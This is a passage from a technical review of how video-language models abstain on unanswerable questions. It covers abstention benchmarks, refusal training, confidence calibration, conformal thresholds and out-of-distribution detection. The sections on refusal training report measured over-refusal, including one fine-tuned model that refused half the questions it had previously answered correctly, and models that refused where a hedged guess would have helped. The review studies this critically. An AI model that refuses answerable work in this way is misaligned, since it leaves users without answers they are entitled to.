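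The test may also measure difficulty more than answerability. Nobody labelled which questions could be answered from the 16 frames. When Al-Ratrout and colleagues supplied a frame from every annotated outfit change, accuracy on this show did not improve. The models also usually kept the same answer when the question named a different character. They apparently could not tell whose clothes they were looking at, and more footage would not have fixed that. They should still have abstained far more often, but LLaVA-NeXT-Video chose option A about 70% of the time, so its zero may partly reflect a preference for that letter.

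### Models from the second half of 2026

Another weakness of VirtueBench is that its unanswerable inputs tend to have fewer frames, so a model could score well by refusing to answer whenever the input is short. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, November 2026) removed this clue by comparing inputs of equal length. Each of its 579 question sets is about which of two actions came first.

In one set, the actions are turning on a lamp and opening a notebook. Four frames from the start and end of the episode show the lamp off and the notebook closed, then the lamp on and the notebook open. Both actions happened, but these frames don't show which came first. Another four frames from the same episode include the moments in between and show the order. The model must answer A, B or "unclear", and the prompt explains when each answer is justified.

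The newest commercial models did very well. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each withheld an order on 96.9% of the insufficient inputs, and Gemini 4 Argon did so on 91.3%. They also gave the right order for 92% to 98% of the sufficient inputs, so they were not simply refusing everything. The best open model, Qwen3.8-27B, withheld an order on 83.3% of the insufficient inputs with reasoning on and 69.5% with it off. MiniCPM-V4.7 matched the commercial models at ordering (93.9%) but withheld an order on only 21.6% of the insufficient inputs.

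Open models most reliably withheld an answer when the frames showed neither action. When one action was visible, many said which action came first. Feng and colleagues conclude that these models answer when the frames are relevant to the question, whether or not they are sufficient to answer it. In a separate query, they asked six models without a reasoning mode whether each action had been established. Five of the six still gave an order in 69% to 100% of the cases where they had correctly reported that only one action was established. TRAPSBench, a 2026 benchmark of simulated physics videos, found a similar mismatch between what models encode and what they express.

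A stricter prompt did not solve the problem. The most explicit wording raised Gemma 4 12B's accuracy to 94.5% on insufficient inputs but lowered it to 18.8% on sufficient ones.

The commercial models look much less reliable when nobody explains the rules to them. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) has 1,721 questions about 598 short clips of everyday activity. Some are answerable, some are unanswerable, and a middle category covers questions with partial evidence. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of bare floor next to finished flooring, and the question is what work comes next. The video doesn't show it, but the finished part narrows the possibilities, so the best response is a guess, labelled as a guess. The blurred object that could be a phone or a wallet would also belong in this category.

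The researchers asked every question twice. The ordinary prompt requested a brief answer, and a second prompt allowed a direct answer, a hedged guess or a refusal. These are the results for five of the ten models:

| Model | Unanswerable: refused, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable: refused, second prompt | Partial evidence: refused, second prompt | Partial evidence: good hedged guess, second prompt |
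|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.9% | 78.0% | 19.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.4% | 86.2% | 34.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.4% | 77.8% | 23.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.6% | 86.8% | 51.3% | 1.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 5.1% | 73.6% | 31.1% | 20.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, even GPT-6.1 Terra answered about half of the unanswerable questions. On the partial-evidence questions, all the models often reached the answer that the clue supported but stated it as fact, and none gave a good hedged guess more than 3.3% of the time. With the second prompt, the models refused far more often, including on many questions where a guess would have been more useful.

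Seven of the eight open models were worst at refusing questions about what happened before or after the clip. They may have handled blur better because a blurred label leaves something visibly wrong in the frames. The two commercial models were instead worst at refusing questions about details that were too small or blurred.

False premises remained a problem even for the newest models. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra accepted a false premise in 46.7% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40.7%. The second prompt cut Gemini's rate to 13.1% but barely changed GPT's.

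Zhang and colleagues also replaced some videos with blank clips or clips from another source. With the ordinary prompt, the two commercial models refused 43% to 73% of the questions paired with these clips, compared with 27% to 40% of the naturally unanswerable questions in the same test. A benchmark that creates unanswerable questions by replacing the footage will therefore overstate how often models refuse naturally unanswerable ones.

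### Training models to refuse

If models answer by default, one remedy is to train them on questions they should refuse. *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does this with questions that presuppose something the video doesn't show. The researchers took existing video descriptions and changed an object, a relation between objects or an attribute such as a color. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a question that fitted the altered description and explained why it could not be answered from the real video. This produced 30,000 training questions, which the researchers mixed with 30,000 answerable ones. The work does not directly test how models handle missing frames.

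The study trained three open models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the target response. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to make the better one more likely than the worse one. The evaluation used 300 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions and measured excessive and missed refusals separately. The excessive refusal score is the share of answerable questions that the model got right before training but refused afterwards. The discretion score is the share of previously missed unanswerable questions that the model refused after training, and the rest are missed refusals.

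| Model | Training | Excessive refusal | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | SFT | 50% | 66% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 14% | 59% |
| VideoChat2 | SFT | 25% | 85% |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 9% | 71% |
| VLM-RLAIF | SFT | 10% | 67% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 8% | 64% |

Before training, all three models scored zero at recognizing unanswerable questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) looks like a better choice than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), especially for Video-LLaVA, which after SFT refused half of the questions it used to get right.

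Yoon and colleagues found that prompting alone helped little. They told untrained models to say when a question was unanswerable and explain why, then scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The instruction raised LLaVA-Video's F1 from 0.00 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 0.02 to 0.12 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.68.

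Prompting may still work in some cases. The smaller LLaVA-Video model refused about 3% of the unanswerable questions here and 0.4% of those in VirtueBench at 64 frames. It refused 73.6% in the test by Zhang and colleagues, where the prompt listed refusal as one of three acceptable responses. The questions also differed, so the prompt's wording may not explain the whole gap. But any claim about whether a model can refuse has to specify the prompt.

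Yoon and colleagues tried one other method that needs no training. A model may correctly answer no when asked whether a video contains a cat, yet still name a breed when asked what breed the cat is. So they had GPT-4 Turbo split each question into yes-or-no questions about whether its objects, attributes and relations appear in the video. This helped, but less than training did, and it made evaluation six times as expensive.

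For still images, Chandu and colleagues created many of their unanswerable questions by editing the picture. Software masked an important object and painted plausible background over it, and GPT-4V wrote a question answerable only from the original image. Fine-tuning on these and other uncertain questions improved models' performance on held-out examples and existing refusal benchmarks. It also reduced calibration error and hallucinations while maintaining accuracy on ordinary image questions. The models might have learned to refuse whenever they detected signs of editing, so the researchers also painted over random objects irrelevant to the question. Performance did not change significantly, which makes that explanation less likely.

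### Does the training teach more than a phrase?

Refusal training may teach a model to answer "the question is unanswerable" based on superficial cues, without checking the video. This could have happened in the study by Yoon and colleagues, because its answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets. The model could have learned to recognize the style of the unanswerable questions, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

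GPT-4o judged whether each refusal gave the right reason. After DPO, Video-LLaVA refused 59% of the unanswerable questions and gave the right reason for about 42% of the full set, while VLM-RLAIF refused 64% and gave the right reason for 55%. Most refusals therefore came with a correct explanation, which a stock phrase could not supply. But the question itself often names the missing thing, so an explanation like "there is no cat in the video" is not hard to guess.

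The other result is more convincing. Yoon and colleagues had people write 100 new unanswerable questions about videos from a different collection. On these, the discretion scores of the two DPO models fell to 40% and 43%. About a third of the improvement disappeared, so some of it may have depended on the style or source of the training questions, but the rest carried over to human-written questions.

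The best evidence comes from a controlled training experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B twice on the same 546 questions, with the image encoder frozen. The runs differed only in the target responses to the 147 partial-evidence questions, which were refusals in one run and hedged guesses that mentioned the visible clue in the other.

Given the prompt that allowed all three responses, the refusal-trained model refused 99.2% of the unanswerable questions. It also refused 91.6% of those with partial evidence and 15.7% of the answerable ones, up from 2.7% before training. The other model gave a good hedged guess on 40.4% of the partial-evidence questions, up from 1.6%, and did about as well on first-person videos, although its training had included none. It guessed on fewer than one in ten questions in each of the other two categories.

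A model that had learned only to repeat a phrase would not have separated the categories this well. Conventional refusal training does seem to teach some recognition of missing evidence, but it also teaches the model to treat any gap as a reason to refuse, which is too crude a rule. Training a model to guess can make it answer questions it should refuse. A third version, trained with both prompts, was the best at hedged guesses (50.2%), but it refused only 63.5% of questions about blank clips, compared with 99.5% for the original model.

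## Confidence scores and the decision to abstain

A developer can have software withhold any answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold, without retraining the model. For a video-language model, that score usually comes from either the probabilities the model assigns to its answer or a number it writes when prompted to rate its confidence.

### Token probability and stated confidence

If the model has to reply with a single letter, software can read the probability of that letter. Longer answers contain several tokens, and engineers combine their probabilities in different ways. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, multiplying them gives 0.36, the probability of the whole answer, while averaging them gives 0.73. A threshold chosen for one method won't work for the other.

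Both numbers measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the words are to be true. The model divides probability between "a phone" and "her phone" even if both are right, a problem that semantic entropy addresses. Some commercial services also do not disclose the probabilities.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, works with any model that can write a number. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may reflect what people usually write more than the question itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models stated 88% confidence on average, adjusted it too little for the question's difficulty, and tended to round to the nearest 5%, as people do. Models that reason before answering rounded less, and their stated confidence was more closely related to their chance of being right.

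Written reasoning makes token probability less useful as a confidence score. The reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the model gives its answer, so the answer is easy to predict from the preceding words whether or not it is correct. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if discarding the least confident answers first removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it does no better than discarding answers at random. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, Qwen3-VL-8B got 63.6% right without reasoning, and its token probability had a ratio of 0.432. The version trained to reason got 80.3% right, but its ratio was only 0.011, barely better than discarding answers at random.

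Welch and colleagues tested the explanation on 3,900 open-ended questions where the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer. They hid every mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model scored without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

Agreement between repeated answers was more reliable. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and used the share that matched the most common one. With the reasoning model, this score rose from 0.345 to 0.767 on MathVista but fell from 0.525 to 0.223 on photographs of pet breeds. The method also requires ten answers instead of one and, like semantic entropy, misses mistakes that the model repeats.

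### How well calibrated are they?

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of overconfidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about photographs, and the token probability of its answers averaged 0.999 and never fell below 0.9. Only 55.6% of the answers were right, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.443. A confidence threshold would have filtered out almost nothing. The paper suggests that the very short answers may partly explain the overconfidence.

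*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared token probability with stated confidence on the same answers. The study tested Qwen2-VL-2B on identifying the food in 100 photographs, using clean copies and 18 degraded versions with blur, glare, poor light and similar faults. The model's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On the clean photographs, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for mean token probability.

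That contrast is the basis of the paper's title, but the model got 99% of the clean photographs right, so the comparison depends on a single error. The photographs with the strongest glare are better evidence because they produced 13 errors. Token probability still did better on them, scoring 0.91 against 0.69 for stated confidence. In the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, while stated confidence stayed at 0.87 and token probability fell by only 0.057. Neither score ranked those answers well, with 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model runs, which would make sense for a kitchen camera at night.

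Large models have this problem too. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus were all overconfident and that their calibration worsened as image quality declined.

Questions with numerical answers are harder to assess. *NICE FACT* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested six open models on kinematics questions, which ask for quantities such as an object's speed in a video. The researchers marked each answer against ten error tolerances, from 90% down to 5%. If the true speed is 6.6 metres per second, an answer of 6.9 is 4.5% off and gets full marks. They then sorted the answers into three levels of accuracy and found that the probability of the model's top answer was very low at all three.

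A low probability doesn't prove that the models were unsure, because similar answers such as 6.6, 6.7 and 6.60 split the probability between them. The more serious problem is that accurate answers did not have distinctly higher probabilities, so a threshold could not have selected them. Lan and colleagues argue that ECE does not apply to such questions, and they propose other measures. One divides the average probability of values near the truth by the probability of the true value, with 1 as the ideal. Their table lists ratios from 0.9 to 6.1, and five of the six models gave nearby values more probability, on average, than the true value. This contradicts their description of the ratios as near zero and their conclusion that the models give too little probability to values near the right answer. The finding that probability did not distinguish accurate answers is therefore more convincing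 than the one about nearby values, but it applies only to token probability, since the study did not measure stated confidence.

### When guessing pays

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't tell a system when to abstain, because that depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

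p − c(1 − p)

The expected score is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). For c = 3, the system should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 0.75. For c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. For c = 0, guessing is always worthwhile, and even a random choice among five options earns 0.2 points on average.

Ordinary accuracy benchmarks set c to 0 because they score a refusal the same as a wrong answer. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy is therefore selecting partly for willingness to guess, and training a model with the same reward pushes it toward guessing. VirtueBench is an exception because it rewards warranted refusals.

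Ortiz's results with Gemini 2.0 Flash show how much the choice of c matters. Without a threshold, the model gave 226 right answers and 70 wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.71 on its stated confidence, it gave 173 right and 18 wrong.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Score without a threshold | Score with the 0.71 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226 | 173 |
| 1 | 156 | 155 |
| 3 | 16 | 119 |

The confidence threshold is worth having only if the harm from a wrong answer outweighs the benefit of about one right answer. That is almost certainly true for an alarm that sends a guard to the house, but probably not for somebody searching old home videos for a funny moment.

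The rule also assumes that p is the true chance of being right. If a model assigns 0.9 confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time, a system with c = 3 will accept them and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

### Rewarding an honest number

A different kind of score makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score for one answer is (r − y)², where r is the reported confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is

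q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when r = q, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. At q = 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, reporting 0.9 gives 0.33, and reporting 1 gives 0.40.

Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between r and y, the expected penalty at q = 0.6 would be 0.48 for an honest report and 0.40 for a report of 1, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty.

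Xiao and colleagues trained models to state confidence about still images, using a term based on the Brier score. The models describe the image, then write a chain of reasoning, and give a separate confidence for each. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower number. A visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 combine to 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. This suits cases like the blurred clip, where sound reasoning cannot make up for a picture the model can't read.

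But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* casts doubt on whether the trained models' confidence scores reflect what they have written. The researchers replaced a model's description of the image with a qualitatively different one and measured how much its confidence changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 4-billion-parameter model's confidence changed by 0.1 or less in about 40% of cases before the training and in 82% to 90% afterwards. The trained 8-billion-parameter model had a good ECE of 0.081, yet its average confidence rose when the researchers hid its reasoning from it.

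The models' expressions of doubt had little effect on their confidence either. After training, more than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck". The researchers measured its confidence just before each such phrase and again at the end of the sentence, and found no systematic fall.

One possible explanation is that a model can do well by learning how often it is right on each type of question. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 50% of the time on the other half. If it reports 0.7 for every question, it is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second would be more informative, but it would improve the Brier score only to 0.17 and leave ECE unchanged at zero.

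### Eighteen frames against six

If confidence reflects how much a model has seen, it should change when the model receives fewer frames. Ortiz tested this with the same 300 NExT-QA questions, split equally among causal questions (why or how something happened), temporal questions (what came before or after) and descriptive questions (what is there). Gemini 2.0 Flash received 12 frames spread over the clip and up to 6 more from its middle third in the full condition, but only 6 frames spread over the clip in the sparse condition.

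With the full set, the 0.71 threshold worked as intended, cutting the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage. But the threshold has few useful settings, because the model mostly wrote the same few confidence values, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removed only two answers. At 0.92, the model gave 52 answers, one of them wrong.

When two-thirds of the frames were removed, leaving six, median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 and the mean fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. Ortiz concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know".

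However, confidence is a forecast of accuracy, so it should fall only as far as accuracy does, regardless of the number of frames. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, from 76.4% to 72.6%, and mean confidence fell by 2.8 points. The model was overconfident in both conditions, but the gap between confidence and accuracy widened by only one point. Ortiz acknowledges that many clips are repetitive enough for a few frames to answer the question.

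To remove information more reliably, Ortiz also supplied six frames from only the first or second half of each clip. The table shows the results for all four conditions. Average stated confidence differs slightly from the figures above because it comes from a separate tabulation. The last two columns come from separate calls in which the model replied with only a letter.

| Frames supplied | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy, letter only | Mean probability of top letter |
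|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, whole clip | 76.4% | 0.818 | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole clip | 72.6% | 0.786 | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half | 74.3% | 0.792 | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half | 74.7% | 0.800 | 78.7% | 0.872 |

Stated confidence followed accuracy closely. With frames from the first half, for example, accuracy fell by 2.1 points and stated confidence by 2.6. Token probability did not follow accuracy closely. In the letter-only calls, accuracy fell by 5.1 points when the second half was missing, but the probability of the top letter fell by only one point. Ortiz's conclusion therefore fits token probability much better than stated confidence.

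All of these changes are small for a test of this size. Treating the two main runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the 3.8-point drop in accuracy that ranges from an 11-point drop to a 3-point rise. Comparing the runs question by question would narrow this interval.

The unchanged median is also weak evidence. The median stays at 0.9 as long as more than half of the answers have a confidence of 0.9 or more, and that share fell from 64.1% to 54.8%. If about 15 more of the 292 answers had dropped to 0.7, the median would have dropped too.

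The threshold results also suggest that confidence partly adapted to the missing frames. At a threshold of 0.71, reducing the input to six frames lowered the number of answers from 191 to 161 and coverage from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate stayed almost the same at 9.3%. If the missing frames had not affected confidence at all, coverage would have stayed the same and any loss of accuracy would have shown up as extra errors.

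But that steady error rate combines opposite changes for different types of question. On causal and temporal questions, the model gave fewer answers above the threshold, and a larger share of them were right. On descriptive questions, coverage stayed at 81% while the error rate rose from 7.4% to 13.6%. This increase, from 6 wrong answers to 11, could be chance, but of these changes it would matter most to a user who relied on the threshold.

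Averages also can't show whether confidence fell on the right questions. The wrong answer about the two dogs still came with a confidence of 0.70. A better test would label which questions can still be answered from the six frames and compare confidence on those with confidence on the rest. Until then, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Ortiz's, which is that this model's stated confidence fell on average when frames were missing but was not a reliable warning about any particular answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

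Ortiz proposes limiting confidence to what the evidence can support, but does not build such a system. Ortiz suggests training signals including the number of frames and the amount of motion. These would be crude measures of the available evidence, since one frame is enough to answer "What colour is the dog?" and 18 may be too few for a brief event.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A model that gets 9.4% of 191 answers wrong may, by chance, get more than 10% of the next 191 wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to allow for this. For each candidate threshold, engineers count the errors among the accepted answers in a labelled test set and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. They then use the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the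 target.

One of their two formulas sets an upper limit on the true error rate by adding √(ln(1/γ) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of accepted answers and γ is the allowed chance that the limit is too low. For Ortiz's 18 errors in 191 answers and γ = 0.05, the limit is 18%. An exact calculation gives about 14%. Both limits are above 10%, so the 0.71 threshold would fail a 10% target. The 0.92 threshold would pass, with a limit of about 9%, if the engineers had fixed it in advance, but the model would answer only 17.3% of the questions. Trying many thresholds makes the test stricter, because γ has to be divided among them.

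Split conformal prediction makes a different promise. Instead of limiting errors among accepted answers, it produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. With 99 labelled clips and an allowed error of 10%, it works like this:

1. Set aside 99 clips, called calibration clips, that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each clip a score that is higher when the model does worse. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
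3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new clip, keep every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7. On the blurred kitchen clip, "phone" has a probability of 0.51 and a score of 0.49, "wallet" has a score of 0.58, and "knife" has a score of 0.93. The system reports "phone or wallet" because both scores are below the cut-off. It could instead abstain whenever more than one answer remains.

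If the new clip is the same sort of clip as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set has at least a 90% chance of including the correct answer. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets. With fewer than nine calibration clips, no finite cut-off can guarantee 90%.

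The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new clips. For any one set of 99 clips, the true figure will usually be between 83% and 95%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of clip, so a system could meet it by doing very well on daytime clips even if it does badly on night ones.

It also doesn't limit errors among the answers a system accepts. Suppose 50 of 100 clips produce two-answer sets that all contain the right answer, and the other 50 produce single answers, 10 of them wrong. Overall, the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, as guaranteed. But if the system abstains on the two-answer sets, 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. A method like Dong and Shinnou's is a better choice for anyone who needs to limit that error rate.

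Both methods assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration clips and the new clip makes no statistical difference. Video easily breaks this assumption. Ninety-nine consecutive frames of one kitchen are almost identical, so they give little information about how scores vary between kitchens. Using clips from separate recordings helps. A changed scene is also a problem, because a cut-off based on daytime scores may not suit thermal footage. Only new calibration data or a correction for the change helps in that case.

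Where the assumption holds reasonably well, the method can correct a misleading estimate of uncertainty. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (Mohamed, Khanbayov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that find when an event happens in a video. The score is how far the true event extends beyond the predicted interval, at whichever end the overshoot is larger, divided by the interval's length. If a model places the pick-up at 10 to 14 seconds and it really lasts from 9 to 16, the larger overshoot is 2 seconds and the interval is 4 seconds long, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would widen every prediction by half its length on each side, doubling its length.

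One of the models Mohamed and colleagues tested was built to estimate its own uncertainty. Its intervals were supposed to contain the whole event 80% of the time but did so only 66% of the time. Conformal calibration restored a valid coverage guarantee without retraining the model. Padding the intervals by hand was not a reliable substitute, because coverage ranged from 9.6% to 100% across six fixed margins. They also show that when several events come from the same video, the loss of coverage shrinks as the events become less dependent on each other.

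Robotics researchers use conformal cut-offs to decide when to stop a robot. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small detector on the internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) of models that control robot arms from camera images and instructions. For the OpenVLA model, one version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.735 on tasks it was not trained on, against 0.538 for the best score based on token probability. The cut-off comes from successful runs, so the guarantee limits how often the system stops a robot that is doing fine, but not how many failures the system misses.

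*SAFE* also calibrates its cut-off on familiar tasks and then applies it to new ones, where exchangeability may not hold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a later failure detector, leaves out the small-sample correction that turns 99 into 100 in the kitchen example, so it describes its error level as approximate.

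## Detecting footage unlike the training data

A video is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if it comes from a different source or is of a different kind than the model's training videos. The thermal kitchen clip is an example. A confidence threshold may fail to reject it, because the model can give "phone" a high probability without having learned what a phone looks like in infrared. OOD detectors try to measure directly how unfamiliar a video is, so that software can reject it or send it to another model.

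### New conditions and new actions

In covariate shift, the categories stay the same but the conditions change, such as when somebody washes dishes at night, in fog or in front of a new camera. Semantic shift occurs when the category is new, such as when somebody descales a kettle and the classifier's list of actions has no entry for that.

Unfamiliar filming conditions and unfamiliar actions call for different responses. A classifier that still recognizes dishwashing at night should answer, so a detector that rejects every dark clip throws away correct answers. The software should reject a clip of someone descaling a kettle, however clear the footage, because none of its labels fits. A detector that responds mainly to appearance could get both cases wrong, rejecting the night clip because it is dark and accepting the kettle clip because the kitchen, lighting and camera are familiar. Most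 research on unfamiliar actions concerns the kettle problem, called open-set recognition, in which a model must classify known actions and reject the rest.

Unfamiliar footage doesn't always lead to a mistake. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) points out that robots can succeed in situations unlike their training data and can fail when nothing in view is unusual.

### Training sets that outsiders cannot inspect

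Anyone with a copy of a public action dataset can check whether it contains thermal video. Video-language models are trained on a large part of the public web, and outsiders cannot search the training sets of most commercial ones. Those sets probably include some thermal video, but outsiders cannot tell whether there was enough for a model to learn from, or whether any of it showed a hand picking up a phone.

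Engineers therefore have to choose a substitute for the training data. They can collect a month of ordinary footage from the kitchen camera and treat anything far from it as unfamiliar, or they can list the expected actions and treat anything else as new. They can also check whether a video was recorded after the model's training ended. Such a video is certainly new to the model, but it may show a familiar activity such as dishwashing. All of these substitutes can misrepresent what the model has learned. For example, thermal footage is far from a month of colour footage, but a model trained on the web might still handle it well.

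### Scores from the model's output

The simplest out-of-distribution (OOD) score is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, max_i p_i. A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. Its weakness is that softmax uses only the differences between the logits, the model's raw scores. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) both give the top answer a probability of 0.9999, although every logit in the second set is 8 lower.

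The energy score keeps that information. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed it for OOD detection in 2020:

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(ℓ_i)

The log-sum-exp of the logits is about 10 for (10, 0, 0) and about 2 for (2, −8, −8). The energy is the negative of this value, so the energies are about −10 and −2. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. The maximum logit takes less compute and almost equals the log-sum-exp in both cases.

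Ordinary training doesn't force the overall level of the logits to reflect familiarity, because adding 8 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, and so the usual training loss, unchanged. The level is often higher on familiar inputs because the network responds more strongly to patterns it has learned. Liu and colleagues also proposed training the model directly to produce this difference. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes their loss as penalizing familiar examples whose energy is above one limit and unfamiliar ones whose energy is below another. This training requires a collection of unfamiliar examples, and the model may not generalize from those to thermal footage of kitchens.

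### Distance to the training data

Other scores use the features in the network's last layer before the output. If z is the feature vector of a new clip, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matters because some features vary more than others. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 in training, a clip 5 units from the mean on the first has a d² of 25, while a clip 5 units from the mean on the second has a d² of only 0.25. Lee and colleagues introduced this score for image classifiers in 2018, with a separate mean for each class.

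Measuring distance from a single mean can miss unusual footage. If normal footage from the kitchen forms one cluster by day and another by night, the mean lies between them, where there may be no clips at all. A strange clip that landed there would look typical. Sun and colleagues (2022) instead measured the distance to the k-th nearest training example, which would be large for that clip. However, this method requires the software to store the training features and search them for every new input.

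### Matching pictures to words

Some models, such as CLIP, turn pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a phone lies close to the words "a photo of a phone". Ming and colleagues used this for OOD detection in 2022. The user lists the expected categories, the model computes the cosine similarity s_i between the picture and each category name, and the score is

max_i exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

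where the temperature T controls how strongly small differences count. A low score means that no category stands out. The user needs no training examples, and "unfamiliar" now means "not on my list". CLIP may have seen thousands of pictures of people descaling kettles, but the activity is still new if the list leaves it out.

The formula has the same weakness as softmax probability. Similarities of (0.30, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.10, 0.10) give the same score, though the second picture matches every label on the list less well. A 2024 method, *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection*, adds many unrelated labels and checks whether the picture matches those instead. For video, averaging the similarities over frames also loses the order of the frames.

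### Counting evidence

Evidential learning changes what the network outputs. For each of K actions, the network gives an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α_k = e_k + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. With S as the sum of the α_k, the predicted probability of action k is α_k / S and the uncertainty is

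u = K / S

These are three cases with three candidate answers:

| Evidence | S | Predicted probabilities | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.1 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 30 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.1 |

Evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9) gives the same probabilities, but u is ten times as high when there is no evidence. This is because u depends on the total amount of evidence, while the probabilities show how it is divided. In principle, thermal footage should produce little evidence for any class, while a blurred clip should produce plenty for both "phone" and "wallet". Unlike an ensemble, evidential learning needs only one pass to make this distinction. To catch blurred clips as well, a user has to check the probabilities, because u is low whenever there is plenty of evidence, even if it is evenly split.

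### Unknown actions: DEAR

In *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, Bao, Yu and Kong (2021) were the first to apply this to video actions on a large scale. Their Deep Evidential Action Recognition (DEAR) method adds an evidential output to an existing action classifier. They trained it on UCF-101, a dataset of 101 actions. The known test clips came from UCF-101 and the unknown ones from either HMDB-51, which has 51 actions, or MiT-v2, which has 305 actions and 30,500 test clips. The table gives the AUROC for telling known clips from unknown ones with four networks.

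| Network | HMDB-51, softmax | HMDB-51, DEAR | MiT-v2, softmax | MiT-v2, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.757 | 0.771 | 0.799 | 0.815 |
| TSM | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
| SlowFast | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.870 |
| TPN | 0.780 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.818 |

DEAR did best in all eight comparisons, but its lead over plain softmax ranged from about 0.005 to 0.04. Its lead over dropout was larger because dropout with ten passes did worse than softmax every time.

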